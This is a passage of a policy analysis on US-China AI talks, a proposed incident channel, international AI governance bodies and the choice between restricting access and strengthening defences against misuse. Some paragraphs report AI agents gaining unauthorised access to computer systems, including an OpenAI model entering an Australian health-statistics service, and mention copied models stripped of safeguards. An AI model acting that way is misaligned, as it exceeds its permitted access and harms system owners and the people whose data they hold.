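The Geneva talks went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, as focused on security and technology. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to steady the overall relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks.

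In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the agreement largely symbolic. It also covered only governments' own use of AI, so it didn't commit either country to stopping terrorists or criminals from misusing it.

It is less clear whether Xi and President Trump agreed anything about AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Zheng writes that the meeting produced a call for more cooperation on AI. But in the sentence China Daily quotes, the Chinese Foreign Ministry lists the agreed areas of cooperation as the economy, trade, energy and "other fields", without naming AI.

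Interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trump visited Beijing in May, and on 19 May a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI. The announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda and did not mention misuse.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down in September

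The trade negotiators took charge of the new talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade consultations on 20–23 September, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published what the leaders had agreed.

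The two texts match closely. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and promise another exchange. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and dates the exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses the term AI and dates the exchange "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

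Neither passage on AI mentions terrorists or criminals, and neither defines "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

Bessent later said that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November, he added that the two governments expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. These remarks are the best evidence that the United States wants to discuss misuse, but they don't bind China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the Chinese summary did not list testing or human control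 among the topics.

### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. China promised more cooperation on AI and drug control in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not yet published its own account. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had asked for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

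The most specific reported result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that a human must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this. If the leaders agreed to it, they went further than their Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a commitment like this, as in Lima, limits militaries and would not stop a private attacker.

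Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The remarks are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules, which is roughly what Qi's parallel safeguards would require.

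The leaders' meeting was separate from the exchange promised for November. The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News) said the two sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as upcoming. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), he suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Of the topics raised so far, this would do the most to prevent misuse, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

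Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use the meeting to publish the military commitment that Bessent described, or a definition of what counts as an incident. Neither would require new concessions if Bessent's account is right.

### How would an incident channel work?

A channel is useful only if both governments know when to use it. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

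The choice of threshold affects which incidents the governments would report. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian health-statistics service, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A similar break-in in China would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. AI agents broke into hundreds of systems in 2026, so Triolo's threshold could produce so many messages that officials stopped treating them as urgent. Under Chan's, the first message might arrive after the damage was done. The governments could instead report minor incidents in a regular summary and keep the urgent line for attacks that are spreading or threaten lives.

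Triolo says that both governments would first need to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. But companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. OpenAI noticed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public, so a duty to report immediately would not have produced an earlier warning.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, describes what Beijing may want from the channel. It calls for a shared classification of risks, followed by rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. The shared classification is a sensible place to start, because if the two governments disagree about which incidents are "serious", each will think the other is hiding some. Penalties for failing to report will be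 harder to agree on, given Trump's hostility to international rules.

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel. Bessent and He lead the talks, but a finance ministry is unlikely to have people who can interpret server records at any hour. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The technical staff would therefore need authority to wake senior officials without first getting approval from several ministries.

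The staff could start by sharing information that reveals little, such as when the attack started, which systems it hit, whether it is continuing and which internet addresses it came from. They would rarely need to disclose how the attacker got past a model's safeguards. Triolo thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well each side protects the information it receives.

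#### Clearing up a false-flag attack

A phone call alone can't show who was behind an attack, because a guilty government would deny responsibility just as an innocent one would. Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how the United States or China would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not deliberate.

Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that the Chinese government ordered an attack that came from servers in China. A denial leaves the chance at 20%, because the government would deny it whether or not it was guilty. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance that an innocent government would supply server records the Americans could check within a day, and only a 10% chance that a guilty one could produce convincing records. The chance that the Chinese government ordered the attack then falls to 4% if the records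 arrive and rises to 36% if they don't.

These percentages are invented, but the example shows a danger in promising quick answers. An innocent government might miss the deadline because a hosting company was slow to reply, and it would look guiltier than if it had promised nothing. Both governments would need to practise with fictional attacks to find out how fast they can get the records.

### Does the channel cover deliberate misuse?

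The September texts do not exclude deliberate misuse, since an "AI incident" could be an accident or an attack. But officials and commentators have mostly described accidents. Yuyuan Tantian writes about models that escape or go out of control. Bessent spoke of one government warning the other about a serious incident involving "its" models, which best fits a laboratory accident. That description could also cover a terrorist's use of an American or Chinese model, but he did not say so. His remark about weapons reaching non-state actors was about the wider dialogue.

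Sisson includes both accidents and deliberate attacks among the possible incidents, which is the better approach because a government under attack often can't tell whether the incident was deliberate. If the channel were only for accidents, officials would have to determine the cause before they could ask for help finding it. A threshold based on the harm done would avoid this problem.

A channel that covers misuse would have to work differently from one for accidents, because the government with the most useful information may not know that anything has happened.

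| Incident | Who probably notices first | What the other government could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agent breaks out of a test | The company or its victim | The model involved, when it escaped and whether the company has stopped it |
| Someone attacks with a hosted model | The victim, or the provider if its monitoring works | Account and payment records, and the attacker's requests |
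| Someone attacks with an open-weight model | The victim | Records from any rented servers; what the model can do |

Accidents mostly require governments to warn each other, but misuse also requires them to ask each other questions. If someone uses a Chinese company's hosted model to attack an American hospital, American officials need to be able to ask who holds the account. The September texts create no duty to answer, and a full reply might require a court order or a formal police request. Officials could at least use the channel to ask the company to preserve the records and close the account.

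If the attacker used an open-weight model at home, the channel would be most useful for sharing signs of the attack so the other country could protect its hospitals.

### What each side distrusts

American officials worry about both Chinese models and how Chinese companies make them. In November, Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale and stripping out their safeguards. It did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this, the Los Angeles Times notes. The United States was also investigating alleged chip smuggling when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

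Some Americans distrust negotiation with China. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by claiming to be behind. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said in May that American policymakers barely supported formal talks on governing AI because they saw a winner-take-all race. Trump has since held such talks. Chan, speaking before the Shenzhen meeting, thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk.

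Chinese officials suspect that safety is a pretext. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that they "naturally view" an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. Chip controls help sustain that suspicion. The United States announced tighter ones on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* quotes a Chinese spokesman calling American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Chinese officials discuss AI safety with Bessent's department, which, according to Mint, helped to write the new rule.

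China has few ways to independently check American claims about safety. British and American testers could examine the Chinese model Kimi K3, but the most dangerous functions of the leading American models are open only to approved users. A Chinese institute studying how well these models resist misuse would largely have to rely on the companies' own claims. The United States could let Chinese experts watch a test of a model's biological safeguards without giving them the model, though it would have to hide the questions and answers that might help an attacker.

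Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai say the trade teams give the AI talks a relatively frequent and stable channel, which the diplomats in Geneva never had. But the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI talks could stop too, even though the reasons for preventing a terrorist attack would not have changed. The incident channel would be more likely to survive a trade dispute if it had its own staff and a written commitment to keep answering during one.

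Some cooperation could also begin below the national level. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out arrangements with China before the federal government does. California is home to several leading AI companies and could plausibly compare testing methods with Chinese regulators. But it could not promise access to American intelligence, which a government would need to identify many attackers.

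## What have international bodies done, and what new ones are proposed?

Talks between the United States and China leave out nearly all the countries where an attacker might live. The United Nations began discussing the risks of AI in 2013, and other large forums have followed. But these bodies have spent little time on malicious actors, and almost nothing they have produced is binding.

### Summits and testing institutes

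At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of intentional misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul six months later, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. That is probably the clearest reference to malicious actors in any of the summit texts. Sixteen AI companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

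Later summits moved on to other subjects. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave more attention to investment and access to AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 focused on how AI could aid development. National Herald's *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats* notes that the British, South Korean and French summits produced only non-binding commitments. Breaking a promise made at Seoul would embarrass a company but would not be illegal.

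The most useful result of the summits for preventing misuse is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, founded it in 2024. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, but the network has no power to obtain a model or delay its release.

An opinion article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo complains that the American institute has turned from safety towards national security and strategic competition under President Trump. The turn to national security may do little harm to work on misuse, because hacking and biological weapons are national-security problems. The institute also worked with its British counterpart in July to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3. The emphasis on competition is more worrying, because Chinese developers have reason to doubt that a bad test result is impartial if an institute's government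 wants to beat China.

The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that governments produce principles faster than they build institutions to carry them out. Governments, companies and researchers increasingly use their own testing methods, so their results are hard to compare. An agreement on which models are too dangerous to publish would depend on solving this problem, because a government is unlikely to hold back a model from one of its own companies based on a foreign test it doesn't trust.

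### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. It also created a Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The panel presented its first report there.

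Neither body can tell a government or a company what to do. Tony Oweke, who helped create both as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments will have a chance to strengthen them only at a review in 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, a digital-rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, said that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

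Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN focus on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country does not have to build its own monitoring system. This would be particularly useful to countries without a testing institute. For instance, if attackers used a model against hospitals in Kenya, officials in Peru could learn what to look for before anyone tried the same method there.

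The UN's counter-terrorism bodies deal with malicious actors more directly. Governments held a high-level session on the misuse of AI and other new technologies during Counter-Terrorism Week in New York, from 29 June to 2 July 2026. Saudi Arabia's ambassador, who co-chaired it, asked for more training and shared expertise, especially for Yemen. The Gulf News' *UAE warns of rising terror threats from AI and emerging technologies* (2026) reports that governments also discussed the review of the UN's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy, a set of recommendations. India's ambassador was disappointed with the review, according to Business Today's *AI Is Redefining Global Terror*. He said the threat had shifted in six months from basic propaganda to the use of AI in terrorists' operations.

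In October, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum on AI and international security. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) lists the misuse of AI by non-state armed groups as one of the forum's three subjects. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all helped fund the centre that runs the forum, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). Their support is a modest sign that the major powers will pay for joint work on this problem. However, UNIDIR's director was vague about what the forum would do, and the guidelines it is preparing for companies will be voluntary.

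#### The Security Council briefing

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for global rules on testing new models and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to 444.hu's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). The ban would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 already cover biological weapons made with AI. Testing rules would add more, since no worldwide agreement requires developers to check whether their models could help someone make such a weapon.

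The British foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that governments must prepare for misuse "even if we test every model", and listed cyber defences, critical infrastructure and financial systems as priorities. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain will make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and wants governments to work towards a single set of global standards.

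IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticises the meeting for giving technology executives a platform but including no outside speaker from civil society or the Global South. It adds that the Council should have considered a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries. Under that proposal, developers would assess risks before releasing a model, independent experts would evaluate the model, and an international agency would oversee frontier AI.

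### What binds anyone?

The European Union's AI Act is the main exception to voluntary commitments. It requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those who don't. In July, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* notes. Those duties mostly concern uses such as recruitment and policing, so the delay has little effect on efforts to prevent terrorism.

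A code of practice explains how developers can comply. They may choose another way, but those who sign the code agree to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- help with cyberattacks
- loss of control over the model
- manipulation of people on a large scale

The first explicitly covers models that make it much easier for malicious actors to obtain these weapons. Signatories also promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if an incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. But the developer of an open-weight model may have nothing to report, because it can't see what people do with their copies.

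| Body or text | What it does about malicious actors | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Warned of misuse at Bletchley, and of non-state actors seeking weapons in Seoul | Nobody |
| Network of AI institutes | Compares ways of testing dangerous capabilities | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Assess evidence and discuss AI in general | Nobody |
| UN counter-terrorism strategy | Recommends policies | Nobody |
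| EU AI Act | Makes developers assess and reduce severe risks | Developers who offer the most capable models in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Protects human rights and democracy, with little on attackers | Countries that ratify it, once it takes effect |

People who work to counter terrorism complain that AI policy seldom lists it as a separate risk. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism told The Media Line that his organisation built its benchmark because no test of AI models dealt specifically with terrorism. Under the EU code, for example, a model that helped someone plan a bombing would not clearly fall under any of the four listed risks.

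The omission is defensible if the aim is to prevent the largest catastrophes, but it would let a developer satisfy the code with excellent safeguards on pathogens and poor ones on explosives.

### Four functions and a standards body

Several proposals would create stronger institutions. The 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, identifies tasks that need doing internationally and divides them among four possible bodies. A commission would build expert agreement about risks and opportunities. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring leading researchers together to work on safety.

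The UN panel now does much of what the commission would have done. The third body would widen access to AI, which could also help malicious actors. It could reduce that risk by giving poorer countries subsidised use of hosted models, which a provider can monitor, rather than copies of the weights. But a government that feared suddenly losing access might prefer the weights.

Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has since described the standards body in more detail in a Foreign Affairs article published on 3 December 2026 (Trager, 2026). He proposes an organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. It would check whether governments regulate their companies properly, but would not inspect the companies itself. Members could set it up with a declaration at a summit. The FATF began with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration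 and has grown from 16 members to 40.

The organisation would write safety standards, and each member would turn them into national law. A standard could forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, or require independent safety tests. The organisation would then certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that complied. If a country did not comply, the Netherlands, for example, could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and other members could cut off cloud services and the best models.

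Trager's design avoids a common objection to arms-control approaches, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* states as "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." Laws are public, so anyone can see whether a country has adopted a standard. Enforcement is harder to see, so Trager suggests using data from the companies that supply computing power and information that leading developers agree to share.

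Some financial regulators want common standards. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that many jurisdictions have no procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*. He warned that a cyberattack on one country's financial system could spread to others.

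The threat to stop trading is strongest against small countries. If members refused to sell chipmaking machines to the United States or China, either could retaliate by withholding its own technology or closing its market. Trager thinks both countries would probably join if their trading partners did. That may be too optimistic about the United States, whose government has rejected much weaker forms of international oversight.

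### International law

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the industry's own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Lawyers could build on a 1949 ruling by the International Court of Justice that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Under that ruling, a government that knew a group was preparing an attack and did nothing could break international law even if it had never signed an agreement on AI.

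A treaty could set clearer duties. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, says that unlike most other high-risk technologies, AI has no international treaty on its dangers. In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, she cites the Antarctic Treaty as a model because its members allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. She argues that lawyers can turn any agreed goal into workable rules, but that political will is lacking.

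Vöneky also wants rules on liability, which would settle whether the company, the state or both must pay when an AI model causes deaths or damage in another country. Liability could make developers more careful about what they publish, though it would not deter a terrorist. To apply it to misuse, governments would have to decide how much blame a developer bears when a criminal alters its model. Few developers could afford to publish weights if they had to pay for every such crime, whereas a duty to test before release would leave careful developers free to publish.

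Rules can also develop without a treaty. A practice becomes customary international law if enough states follow it because they believe the law requires it. El Espectador discusses whether the many existing AI principles, which increasingly resemble one another, might lead to such law. This would take a long time, and a state that had objected consistently from the start could claim that the new rule did not bind it.

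### A coalition and a treaty to stop superintelligence

The 2024 Hoover Institution report *Defense against the AI dark arts*, by Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, proposes a security partnership that relies less on universal rules. The US government, AI companies and American allies would assess what the worst attackers could do with the best models and prepare joint defences. The allies could begin without waiting for China or the UN. They could test Chinese open-weight models as soon as these came out, but could not delay their release.

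A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 goes much further. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they fear could kill everyone, until scientists know how to do so safely. They say that stopping development would also reduce misuse.

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a 500th of the largest published estimate for training an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Countries in the treaty would deny AI chips to those that did not join.

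A limit on training operations gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today, so they also want to ban research that would make frontier AI more capable or efficient. A government concerned only with misuse would find it hard to justify such a ban, which could last for decades and would block useful systems along with dangerous ones.

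### One group with a downloaded model

Suppose four people want to use a biological weapon in a neighbouring country. Their own country has joined none of these arrangements. They have downloaded a capable open-weight model and run it on their own server, which has no AI chips. The table shows what each proposal could do about them.

| Proposal | Before they begin | While they prepare | After an attack |
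|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation | Sets standards that could stop developers from publishing models this dangerous | Almost nothing | Revises the standards |
| Trager's standards body | Presses governments to require tests before release; threatens the group's country with loss of trade | Almost nothing, since the group rents no computing power | Tightens the standards; may press the country harder |
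| Duties and liability under international law | Give developers and governments a reason to take care | Let other governments demand that the country act on a warning | Support claims against a government or developer at fault |
| Zelikow and colleagues' coalition | Tests the model and prepares defences | May discover the plot through intelligence and warn the target | Helps to identify the attackers and limit the damage |
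| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Stops members from training much more capable models | Almost nothing, since the server is too small for its monitoring rules | Little, since its enforcement is aimed at superintelligence projects |

Everything in the first column except the coalition's work depends on when the developer published the model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could not stop the group from using weights published before it took effect. They would instead ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations.

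That limit would stop the group from making the model much more capable but would still allow smaller changes. Training normally takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. Further training a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^19 operations, or 1/3,000 of the limit.

If the developer had not yet published the weights, the country where it was based would matter far more than the country where the group lived. The body Trager proposed would help, because a government that wanted to keep trading in chips and cloud services would have a reason to make its developers test for biological risks before release. This would work only if every country with a capable developer took part, or feared exclusion enough to comply.

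Police normally catch people while they are preparing a weapon, yet most of these proposals would do almost nothing to help at that stage. The coalition might help because it would not need the group's country to join, but it would still have to learn about the plot, perhaps from an informant, and persuade the local police to act. If they refused, the neighbouring country could use the warning to prepare. An agreement on AI models would therefore need to include help for police forces, or governments would have to arrange that help separately.

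### Objections from Washington

The US government opposes global regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, 444.hu reports. At the same meeting, China's ambassador asked for stronger rules, crisis management and international cooperation. A few days earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*).

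Kratsios has a point about detailed rules, which could be out of date before governments finished negotiating them. But governments often regulate things that scientists do not fully understand. Drug regulators approve medicines without fully knowing how they work, if trials show that they are safe enough. In National Herald, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise suggests that AI developers might have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. Testers can find out whether a model helps beginners work with pathogens even if they cannot explain how it does so.

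The American position has also been less consistent than these statements suggest. In March 2024, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which all members supported, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Can AI learn to obey the law*. Under Trump, the country has helped pay for UNIDIR's new centre. The United States appears more willing to support research and dialogue than to let an outside body judge American companies.

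National law might avoid this objection. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes Amodei's proposal to independently test every model above a certain size for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under the proposal, the US government could block the release of models that failed. If Congress passed such a law for its own reasons, the United States might meet most of Trager's standards without accepting any foreign authority over its companies.

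### Objections from developing countries

Many developing countries object that others write the rules and then expect them to comply. Prothom Alo gives the example of the 46-member Global Partnership on AI. To join, a country must endorse principles drawn up by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but many of the countries now invited to join had no part in writing them. The same objection applies to Trager's model, because most of the countries that have promised to follow the FATF's standards are not FATF members.

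Governments also differ about what makes AI dangerous, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* finds the sharpest differences between developed and developing countries. A government without a large data centre may worry more about being shut out of the technology than about a terrorist using it. The World Internet Conference report treats unequal development and unequal capacity to govern AI as obstacles to cooperation, and recommends a UN-centred framework. An article on Singapore Law Watch defends the UN's slow procedures on the grounds that every country has a seat.

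China has responded to this demand with a new World AI Cooperation Organization of 38 countries, which is meant to help developing countries build and use AI. In *China's maritime playbook for AI*, Browne (2026) doubts that China's motives are generous. He expects China to make its partners dependent on its open models while the United States builds a rival group of mostly rich countries around the supply of chips and minerals. If the two groups adopted different safeguards, attackers could choose the weaker set.

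Supporters of small coalitions answer that a body with nearly 200 members would take too long. In September 2025, a group of AI experts asked governments to agree on "red lines" for the most dangerous uses and capabilities by the end of 2026. With less than a month left before that deadline, Trager saw little hope that the United States and China would accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but he thinks a small group could set up a standards body within months.

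When the goal is to prevent misuse, acting quickly and including more countries conflict less than they seem to. The four people in the example are hard to stop because they live in a country outside the agreement. Its government has little reason to search for them on behalf of foreigners who wrote the rules without it and offer it nothing. The former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Palacio, 2026) that a framework will be legitimate only if developing economies and middle powers have a voice. Their participation would also help prevent attacks, because they control the police, ports and laboratories on their own territory.

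Middle powers could also act without waiting for the United States or China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Brazil, Japan and South Africa to require safety tests and independent audits from any company selling AI in their combined markets. The countries would share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed the related idea of an international AI agency.

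Losing access to a market matters little to a developer that only gives its weights away, but most developers of leading open models also sell a hosted version. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights. A large group of countries could have made Moonshot's access to their customers depend on the results of tests done in that time. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a common position before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

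## Should governments restrict access or strengthen defences?

Once a malicious actor has downloaded a capable model, most of the proposed agreements can do little to stop them. Governments could try harder to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, which is called nonproliferation. Or they could assume that the capabilities will spread and invest in resilience, a society's ability to block attacks, limit the damage and recover. Most people in this debate want some of both. They disagree about how long governments can keep a capability away from attackers, and about how much intrusion and loss of freedom the attempt justifies.

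### The case for restricting access

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy for keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes its three parts: tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights against theft, and building safeguards into models. Under a separate part of the proposal, rival states would threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance in AI.

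Restricting access requires far fewer organisations to act than strengthening defences does. Only a few companies develop frontier models, whereas defending every likely target means reaching thousands of hospitals, water companies and power stations, many of which have no security specialist.

A restriction is also easier to reverse than a release, because a developer can't recall published weights. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety, because a government that waits for proof of danger may find that the model responsible is already public.

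Relying on resilience also means accepting that some attacks will get through. That is more reasonable when the damage can be repaired, as when a city loses electricity for a week, than when people die, as they would in the first months of a pandemic.

### The case for strengthening defences

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that some people will attempt attacks and that a single attack could kill millions, but she doubts that governments could restrict access for long. Governments can always monitor the most advanced AI by watching the few companies that spend the most. But any given ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, gets cheaper over time, so a government that wants to restrict it has to watch more people each year.

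Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Many defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use this example to argue that governments should concentrate on the places where attacks happen. They also think that nonproliferation creates weaknesses. If most software relies on a few permitted models, a flaw in one of them affects all the software that uses it, much as computer worms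 in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. And if a country has neglected its other defences, one theft of a model's weights could leave it exposed.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such defences into three kinds. Avoidance makes an attack harder or more costly to attempt, defence stops an attempt from causing its first harm, and remedy limits the harm that follows. The table applies this scheme to two attacks.

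| | Attack on a hospital's computers | Release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to prosecute hackers who live abroad | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Repaired software; tools that detect intruders | Air filters and masks |
| Remedy | Backups; neighbouring hospitals that can take patients | Early detection, treatments and vaccines |

Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with adapting to climate change, where measures such as sea walls complement cuts in emissions. They likewise want adaptation to AI to complement safeguards, not replace them.

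### What would strict controls cost?

In 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Pre-release tests score low on this scale, while requiring a licence for every new model would score high.

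The two researchers point to earlier attempts to restrict technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress later passed a narrower law against knowingly helping someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It eventually relaxed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

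Encryption is a good precedent for hacking tools because defenders need them too. It is a weaker precedent for a model that could help design a biological virus, because no single use of encryption could start a pandemic.

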